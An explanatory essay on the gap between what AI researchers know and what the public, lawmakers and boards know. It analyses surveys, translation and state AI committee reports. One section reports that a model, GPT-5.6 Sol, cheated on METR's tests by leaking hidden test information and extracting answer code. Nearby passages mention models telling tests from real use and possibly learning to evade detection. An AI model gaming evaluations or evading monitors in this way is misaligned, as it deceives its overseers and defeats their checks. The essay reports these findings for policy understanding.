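# The knowledge gap between AI researchers and the public, lawmakers and boards, and the case for funding translation

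## What the knowledge gap is, and what translation means

The knowledge gap is the difference between what people who build and study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) know about it and what most voters, lawmakers and company directors know. Specialists know more about what the systems can do and how they fail, but much of what they know is how little anyone, including them, understands about why the systems behave as they do. Translation tries to narrow the gap by restating specialist findings so that non-specialists can use them, while keeping the uncertainty and disagreement about those findings. Governments, foundations and researchers pay for several forms of translation, including expert reports, briefings, fellowships and journalism. Whether they should pay for more depends on what the gap consists of.

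"Knowledge gap" has an older meaning in communication research. According to *Theories and models of science communication* (2022), Tichenor and colleagues proposed in 1970 that people with more formal education pick up information from the mass media faster than others do, so publicity tends to widen the gap between the most and least educated. Their hypothesis compares groups within the public, whereas the AI gap is between specialists and nearly everyone else, including very well-educated people. The older idea still suggests that material for "the public" may mostly reach those who already read a lot.

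### What a specialist may know and a decision-maker may not

Knowledge of what current systems can do goes out of date fastest. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park and drew on more than 100 experts. It reported that AI agents (systems that plan and use software tools with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also described the systems' ability as "jagged", since a system that answered graduate-level science questions might still miscount the objects in a picture. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, and an official who memorized its list of limits that winter would need to recheck the whole list by the following autumn. Specialists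 also have trouble knowing what systems can do, because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in use.

The way developers make these systems changes more slowly, and much else depends on understanding it. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and nobody writes out the rules they follow. Developers start with a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. They feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make it a little less wrong. After weeks or months, the network contains internal patterns that no engineer chose. In a later stage, called post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics. As a result, developers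 can see every number in the model but cannot tell from those numbers why it gave one answer and not another. Bengio and colleagues write that developers also cannot fully predict or control what it will do.

A person may hear many times that AI poses a particular risk without ever hearing the premises of the argument. One such risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues say this would require systems with the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them enough access and permission to do damage. They cite experiments as evidence for the tendency. In one, researchers gave systems feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at convincing human judges but not at being right. In another, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers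 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither system was dangerous, but both acquired an aim that nobody had intended. Someone who has never heard of such cases will probably picture a machine that turns malicious, and will reasonably find that silly.

The knowledge gap also includes the extent of disagreement among specialists, which surveys measure only roughly. A minister who has met one eminent researcher may know nothing about what the rest of the field thinks. Someone who knows that experts are divided on a question is better informed than someone who has confidently accepted one side's answer. Bengio and colleagues left open whether progress to 2030 will stall, hold its pace or accelerate sharply, and they described economists as divided over whether AI will cut employment by much.

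Translation can close only part of the gap. Some of the knowledge lawmakers lack does not exist, such as a full explanation of a model's inner workings. Companies keep other knowledge to themselves. Bengio and colleagues observe that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test the most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. A disclosure rule might make that information available, but clearer writing would not. Translation helps when a finding is already public but the people who need it have not read it or could not follow it.

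### Knowledge and opinion

An opinion gap is a difference in judgement, for instance in how worried or hopeful people are about AI. It can exist between people who know the same things about it.

The debate among prominent AI commentators looks similar. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to find where their premises differed. Disagreements about jobs and existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) usually stemmed from forecasts or causal beliefs, and rarely from current facts. Definitions and values mattered more in disagreements about AI companions.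 The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who hold sharply opposed views, agree about the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether the world could recover from a failure.

The guests of one podcast are a limited sample, and language models extracted and compared their reasoning, with two human coders checking the results for thirty speakers. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, which kept small groups of opposing experts talking for months, also found that they disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and that their views converged little. If people who know the facts this well still disagree this much, giving lawmakers the same facts will not bring them into agreement with researchers, who disagree among themselves.

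### The deficit model and its critics

Many scientists have assumed that people disagree with experts mainly because they lack facts, which seems to imply that supplying the facts will change their minds. This view, known as the deficit model, appeared in social science in the 1980s and has a poor reputation there. Nerlich (2017) quotes a handbook definition that describes the model's view of communication as "linear, pedagogical and paternalistic".

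The broadest test is *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008), which reanalysed the raw data of 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Each survey included a short quiz (do lasers work by focusing sound waves?) and questions about attitudes. After allowing for age, gender and education, the paper found a small link between quiz scores and favourable attitudes, with a pooled coefficient of 0.08. This means that a person who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the step from the middle of the ranking to the top sixth, was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. The coefficient was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general, about zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. But when the quiz tested biology and genetics instead of general science, scores did predict attitudes to modified food.

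These correlations cannot settle whether teaching someone a fact changes the person's mind. They are evidence against expecting agreement to follow from general knowledge, but much weaker evidence against informing people, and some critics have overreached in arguing against it. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, point out that the weak link between knowledge and attitudes concerns one kind of textbook knowledge. They write that communication about risks and benefits, social norms, trustworthiness and what people can do for themselves does affect beliefs and feelings, even when it is one-way. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, had already found that knowledge matters to attitudes, in more complicated ways than the deficit model allows.

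The model's adherents usually wanted to explain why the public resisted new technology, and they expected facts to calm people down. Those who want AI risk more widely known often hope for the opposite, that lawmakers would worry more if they knew what researchers know. Both assume that learning the facts will shift people's attitudes, and the surveys support the second version no better than the first.

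### Translation, advocacy, lobbying, education

A translator succeeds if the listener understands, even if the listener then votes against the translator's own preference. Advocacy is communication meant to win support for a stated position or policy. Lobbying is advocacy aimed at lawmakers or officials, usually on behalf of an employer or client. Education is not tied to a particular decision. For example, a course on how language models work prepares a congressional aide for questions that may come up later.

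One speaker can do several of these in the same hour. In *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that the chipmaker Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a clear commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Such an expert could say only true things and still leave out facts that weigh against the company's interests. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, tells Transformer that legislators need a "broker" who can help them "understand what they’re not being told".

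The political scientist Roger Pielke gave the best-known description of that role in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In his scheme, a scientist may publish without taking an interest in the decision, or may act as an arbiter, who answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one option and so tries to narrow the choice. An honest broker sets out the range of options and their probable results, and leaves the decision to those with the authority to make it. Pielke had no objection to advocacy itself, but he criticised advocates who present a political preference as though it followed from the science. Translation includes the work of both arbiters and brokers. Bengio and colleagues, who review evidence and make no policy recommendations, are closest to arbiters in Pielke's scheme, while a briefing that compared five possible laws without favouring any would be a broker's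 work.

### How ideas travel, and what slows them

Few decision-makers hear from researchers directly. Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential campaign. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they suggested that ideas pass from the media to a minority of attentive people, and from them to everyone else. Communication researchers call this the two-step flow. The intermediaries who pass on specialist ideas about AI include journalists, fellows, advisers, lobbyists and writers of popular books. An intermediary who misreads a finding passes the mistake on to everyone who relies on them.

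Even a faithful intermediary has to decide how much to explain. Inferential distance, a term that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in 2007, is the number of explanatory steps between what an audience already accepts and the claim in question. A specialist may find it nearly obvious that good behaviour in safety tests is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. An outsider must first accept that developers train models rather than program them line by line, then that training rewards what evaluators can see, and then that, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use. Without those steps, the claim sounds paranoid. Speakers tend to skip the steps they no longer notice taking. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of conclusions in the podcast interviews rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

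Somebody has to put the missing steps back, and researchers have little reason to do it. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) borrows the idea of technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. When a researcher publishes an idea without explaining it well, every reader has to work it out again, and research debt is the accumulated extra work. If explaining an idea takes effort *a*, and each of *N* readers then needs effort *b* to understand it, the total is roughly *a* + *bN*, because the writer explains the idea once but every reader has to understand it separately. Suppose an analyst spends ten hours on a note that cuts the time a member of the US Congress needs to understand a result from thirty minutes to two minutes. Across 535 members, that saves about 250 hours.

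Olah and Carter were writing about researchers reading one another, and the formula only partly applies to politics. A member of Congress who has no two-minute note will seldom do the thirty minutes of hard reading and will more likely read nothing, so the loss is ignorance rather than wasted hours. Their remarks on who can do the work apply better. A good explanation often means recasting the idea, which can take as much understanding as the discovery did, so institutions cannot simply hand the job to people who do not know the subject. Olah and Carter thought that plenty of people would like to do this work but lack a career path, training and recognition. Raemon applies the same idea to AI safety in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work in that field. Olah and Carter's account is a good reason to think that explanation is in short supply,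 though it rests on two practitioners' experience rather than a measurement.

### One test result, told two ways

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can run unattended, as eWeek explained in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

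The measure failed this time because the estimate depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run in the same test set-up. In one task, the model slipped code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

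| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the estimates robust.

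A one-line headline could run:

> Testers could not put a reliable number on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, because it cheated

That line gives readers the main result without false precision. It leaves out who the testers were and what cheating means here, and many readers will wrongly conclude that nobody has any idea how capable the model is. METR went on to make a judgement from other evidence.

Published headlines simplified the finding to different degrees. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* went on to say "more than any model before it", but the comparison covered only public models in one group's set-up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* is closer to the finding. The article compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots, which would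 make you doubt the scale. The proportions are right, but a reader will naturally trust the barefoot reading, and METR does not trust its equivalent, 11.3 hours, either.

A note for a legislator, in three sentences, might say:

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. It got about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 when it ignored the cheating, and more than 270 when it counted the cheating as success. METR trusts none of these figures. It judges from the long-term trend and from other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model is not far ahead of the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the text. It says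 the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

From this, the legislator knows why the figures differ, what the testers still believe, and how much to rely on the figures. She can ask a sensible question at a hearing, such as who decides what counts as cheating. She does not get the confidence intervals or the warning that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

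She also misses the most surprising inference in the evaluation. METR took some reassurance from the misbehaviour because it was overt and OpenAI had caught and shared examples of it, which suggests that the company would catch worse tendencies too. A later model that misbehaved much less might worry the testers more, since it could have learned to evade detection. This reasoning needs more explanation than a subordinate clause allows, and without it the point would read as a paradox or as public relations.

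Another equally honest translator might have used the last sentence for that point and left out the confidentiality agreement. METR states that traditional tests before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, and that finding out requires deep access to internal systems. Reporting that statement is translation, but adding a fourth sentence that used it to urge the legislator to require developers by law to open their internal systems to outside testers would be advocacy.

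## Surveys that compare AI experts with the public

Most estimates of the gap between AI experts and the public come from surveys in which researchers ask a group of experts and a sample of the public the same questions. The two groups' answers differ widely, but nearly all the questions call for a judgement or a prediction, so the results mainly show differences in opinion and provide little evidence about differences in knowledge.

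### Hopeful experts, wary public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the best-known pair of surveys. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024, using a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Between 14 August and 31 October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States. To find them, it listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences, on subjects from engineering to policy and ethics, and kept those who confirmed that their work related to AI. Nobody has a census of AI experts to weight the sample against, so the expert figures describe only the people who answered.

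| Share who gave each answer | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
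| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

Experts expect far more good to come of AI than the public does, but they worry about false information and bias as much as the public and want regulation about as much. Majorities of both groups, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts, had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

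Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) brought these figures to a wider audience in its annual compilation of data, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The report's highlights describe experts and the public as disagreeing on "nearly everything about AI's future", apart from harm to elections and personal relationships. The last three rows of the table do not fit that description. The technology news site The Next Web covered the report in *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap*, but the Pew data cannot show that the gap is widening, because the expert answers come from a single round in 2024. The newer Pew survey in the index, of 5,023 adults in June 2025, covered only the public. It found that 47% of adults said they had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, but this measures exposure rather than understanding.

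*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey of researchers, with a similar mixture of results. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 replies from 92 countries. Some of the questions came from 2023 surveys of the British public, so the two groups answered in different years and partly in different countries, though UK researchers answered much like the rest. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57% of the UK public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, could see no positive effect on people's lives. Yet when asked to pick possible harms from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse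 customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact.

### Worried about harm, but expecting slower change

The public expects AI to progress more slowly than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects numerical forecasts from both groups, and Stanford HAI summarises 68 of them. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The median expert forecast for AI's score in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 25 percentage points higher than the public's. For the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles that year, it was 8 points higher. For 2040, experts put the chance of a transformative technological event 30 points higher than the public did.

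The public gave higher forecasts than the experts on some questions. It expected AI to use more electricity and thought AI was more likely to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

The index's highlights contain a misprint. According to them, experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The chapter itself gives the median expert forecast as 18%, and the top quarter of expert forecasts starts at just over 30%. (The chapter also gives 18% for 2027, so one of those two years is probably wrong too.) A legislative aide who read only the highlights would report that experts expect eight times as much AI at work as the public does, but the ratio in the chapter is less than two.

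Expecting AI to progress more slowly can make people less worried about its effects. The public is more pessimistic than experts about employment in general, but only 33% of the adults Pew Research Center surveyed expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 62% of experts. The public is probably also less likely than experts to expect driverless trucks to work well within 20 years, which would fit its lower forecast for driverless taxis.

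For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 scenarios involving AI for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and felt more positive about them overall. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Even if a briefing brought a voter's estimates of risk and benefit into line with an expert's, the voter would therefore still tend to like the technology less, and further information about AI might not change that.

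People would have more reason for alarm if they adopted the experts' view of how fast AI is moving and kept their own view of its harms, but less if they adopted the experts' view of its benefits. We cannot tell from the surveys which effect would be stronger.

The survey that covers the gravest harms is now mainly of historical interest. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 machine-learning researchers and 396 registered US voters. It covered 18 ways in which AI might harm whole societies, from biased decisions to human extinction. Respondents used sliders to rate how likely each harm was "in the next decade or two" and how much it would matter, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, voters rated the harms as more likely and more serious than researchers did,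 and a larger share of voters wanted to slow AI development. The two groups ranked the harms in much the same order. Both thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, and only about 26% of voters and 15% of researchers wanted companies to do most of it.

The opening text of the questionnaire may have pushed the ratings up by presenting a prediction as the accepted view. It told respondents that people expected advanced AI to transform society in the coming decades as it outperformed humans at more and more tasks. The expert sample is also weak, because only 118 of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed finished the survey, despite the offer of a $50 gift card. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the voters were alarmist or the experts were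 complacent, perhaps because experts have reasons to play down risks that their own work may create.

### Questions with right answers

None of these surveys asked both groups a question that already had a known right answer. Whether AI will be good for the country depends on what a person wants for the country as well as on what AI does. Forecasts come closer to measuring knowledge, because some of them can eventually be checked. At the end of 2030, for example, someone can count the driverless taxi trips and see which group's forecast was closer. Until then, disagreement with the experts doesn't show that the public is mistaken, because the experts may be wrong.

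"Don't know" answers can suggest a lack of knowledge. About a third of adults told Pew Research Center they were unsure whether AI would help or harm them. When pollsters asked what data AI companies should be allowed to train their models on, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. But declining to predict the next 20 years can also be good judgement, and specialists who give an answer do not necessarily know.

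People's ratings of their own knowledge are not much better. In a 2025 Ipsos poll of 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, about two-thirds of respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only about half said they knew which types of products use it. Some of the people who claimed to understand AI evidently did not know which products use it.

Pew also tested the public for *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023). In December 2022 it asked about 11,000 US adults six multiple-choice questions about where AI is used in everyday life, such as in email or online shopping. Only 30% answered all six correctly. Pew did not test experts, and the questions were about recognising AI rather than understanding it. A lawmaker could answer all six correctly without knowing that developers train models instead of writing their rules, or that good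 results before release are a weak guide to performance afterwards. Testing both lawmakers and researchers on those points would measure the knowledge gap far more directly than another question about excitement and concern.

### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Researchers who build AI do not necessarily know the work of those who study its dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Respondents rated their familiarity with four AI safety terms and four machine-learning terms on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

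| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different aims to seek the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
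| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. The 63% who were least familiar with it include people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

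Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training examples. Anyone who trains a model in the ordinary way does roughly this. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most respondents did not know the term for the argument that predicts this. Field's figures are good evidence that many AI researchers have not read the safety literature, but weaker evidence that they have never considered the problems it discusses.

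Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises, which is the deficit model again, applied to experts. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worrying about AI may also lead people to learn the terms. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, and their answers alone would produce some correlation.

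Field also tested whether a short reading would change respondents' views, giving each person one of four at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. No reading had a statistically significant effect, but only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

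### Which experts, and which question

Survey results for AI experts depend heavily on which experts are sampled. In the Pew Research Center sample, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private companies. The experts had no majority view on jobs: 39% expected fewer, 33% expected not much difference and 19% expected more.

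Asking experts whether they are "more excited" or "more concerned" also hides that many are both hopeful and worried. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 41%, saw a great deal of both, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

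Small changes in a survey question can change how worried AI experts appear. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and classed 3% of the answers as existential risk, well below malicious use (11%) and misinformation (9%). They present this as a corrective to the attention that extreme risks get in the media and in policy. But they counted answers about alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Including these would bring the total to at most about 10%, since one answer could fall into several categories. More importantly, the question covered only each respondent's greatest worry, so a researcher who fears fraud most may still think that AI has a real chance of destroying civilisation.

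Questions that ask about catastrophe directly get very different results. Field found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also reports that in an earlier survey by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the long-term effects of AI, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that kind of question because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their objection is reasonable, but their own question has the opposite fault of not counting anyone's second-biggest worry. An advocate could accurately quote either the 3% or the 77% to a legislator, and the two figures would give her opposite impressions of what the field believes.

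### Experts' forecasts, and why experts differ

Experts have also underestimated AI, at least in some of the cases that can be checked. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the specialists' median forecast was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in 2030. A comparison group of generalists with excellent forecasting records said 2035. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025, about five years before the experts' date and ten before the generalists', so expertise helped on this question. If the experts on the institute's newer panel are also underestimating AI, the public's forecasts of AI capabilities are further from the truth than the comparison with experts suggests. However, a contest result is easier to reach than widespread use, and the tournament is not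 evidence that experts also underestimate how quickly offices or hospitals will adopt AI.

Experts' long-range forecasts are less stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the date by which experts gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 AI Impacts survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and such a large revision suggests that progress had surprised many of the people who worked on it. Yet when the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. A lawmaker who hears only one of these dates won't know how much the forecast depends on the wording of the question.

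The best-informed people disagree even though they know the arguments. The guests in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed included some of the most prominent figures in the field, and their disagreements on existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts. Optimists tended to argue that no credible path leads soon to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, or that a designed system will lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. Pessimists tended to argue that such a system could pursue goals with no place for humans, or that the technology would advance faster than humans could oversee it. Field suspects that many ordinary researchers have never worked through these arguments, but the leading sceptics have heard them and reject them.

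Forecasts made up 48% of the underlying disagreements about employment, compared with 26% of those about existential risk. The main dispute was whether new kinds of work would replace the old, as they have before. People who shared a forecast did not always agree. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, so they could have given the same answer to Pew's question about whether there will be fewer jobs. But they differ over whether the gains will be widely shared, whether displaced workers will recover without new policies, and how much the government owes them if they do not.

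## What lawmakers know about AI, and who informs them

Legislators have to vote on AI whether or not they understand it. Most of the direct evidence on how much they know comes from asking them to rate their own knowledge or give opinions, rather than to answer factual questions. Committee reports also show which risks lawmakers thought worth discussing, and lists of witnesses and meetings show whom they heard from.

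### Self-ratings and small surveys

In 2023, several members of the US Congress rated their understanding of AI from one to ten for Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5, and Representative Nancy Mace said "eight or nine". Representatives Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, and Don Bacon, who said he had read a couple of books on AI, both gave themselves about five. People who know a subject well can see more of what they are missing, so the two fives probably mean different things, and the ratings are a poor way to rank these politicians by knowledge.

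*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew the random samples. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and 504 did so a year later. Across both years, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI at the time, and 30% said they would. (The paper gives the first figure as 54% in one place.) Most officials (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they may have seen little reason to learn about AI.

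Self-ratings like these are better evidence of whether officials want information than of how much they know. Officials who say they are badly informed will probably accept a briefing, but those who wrongly believe they understand the subject probably won't, so some of the 30% may need help more than those who asked for it.

Between the two rounds, officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT came out in the same period. Many officials had clearly heard more about AI by 2023, but a survey of attitudes doesn't measure whether they also understood it better.

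Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports a more recent and much smaller poll, from March 2026, in which 40 members of Ohio's 132-seat legislature anonymously answered six questions. Most said they used AI in their work. When asked whether government should use AI more, 38% were undecided, and 39% were undecided about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, 7% wanted state regulation and 20% were undecided. Among Republicans, the figures were 28%, 40% and 24%, and another 8% opposed any regulation. These percentages match a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% is one person. Lawmakers who are undecided about a policy may still understand the technology.

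In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff tried to reach every state legislator in the country. Starting in December 2021, they emailed 7,355 legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. The sample was similar to state legislators as a whole in sex and in the split between upper and lower chambers, but it was more Republican (65% compared with 54%).

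That resemblance does not extend to interest in AI, which is presumably what leads someone to answer an email about it. Suppose one legislator in ten follows AI closely, and those who do are ten times as likely as the rest to reply. They would then make up more than half of the replies. In the survey, 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, but that figure may be a poor estimate of the share among all legislators.

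Comparing the parties within such a sample is somewhat safer, if the same kind of person replied from each. Jacobson and colleagues asked respondents to rank seven groups by how important it was for policymakers to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. But on average, both parties put academics and think tanks second on ethical and social questions, and third on security and economic competition. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support legislation to increase the government's own expertise in AI. University researchers could apparently have found listeners in both parties, but it would have been harder to win support for hiring more experts into government. These responses predate ChatGPT, and Jacobson and colleagues think the parties have since moved further apart on AI.

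### The risks that state committees left out

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 US states had set up a committee to study AI and advise on policy, and that 18 of these committees had published a report. They compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents and sorted into 24 categories.

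The team counted only explicit statements of risk, such as "there is a risk that individual data is leaked", and excluded general statements such as "data privacy is important". One researcher matched each risk to one or more of the catalogue's categories, consulting colleagues when necessary. A passing mention counted as much as a whole chapter. For each risk, the percentages below show the share of state reports and the share of the catalogue's research documents that mention it.

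| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 0% | 48% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 16% | 41% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 22% | 56% |
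| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 50% | 33% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |

The first row is the closest to loss of control. Its zero is striking because one sentence would have been enough for a report to count, although a lone coder can miss a sentence. The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, which is impossible with a whole number of reports out of 18. The table's 16% fits three reports. The paper also sometimes mistakenly calls Arkansas "Alaska", although Alaska has no such committee.

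Committee members may have known about the risks their reports omitted. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the documents in the catalogue were written to list and classify AI risks, so they mention more of them than a committee with a practical task would. Ten of the 18 committees wanted to improve government services with AI, and 11 wanted economic growth. A member deciding whether a state agency should use a chatbot could reasonably have left rogue AI to the federal government. The researchers interviewed nobody, so the members' own views remain unknown. The reports, dated 2020 to 2025, are also getting old.

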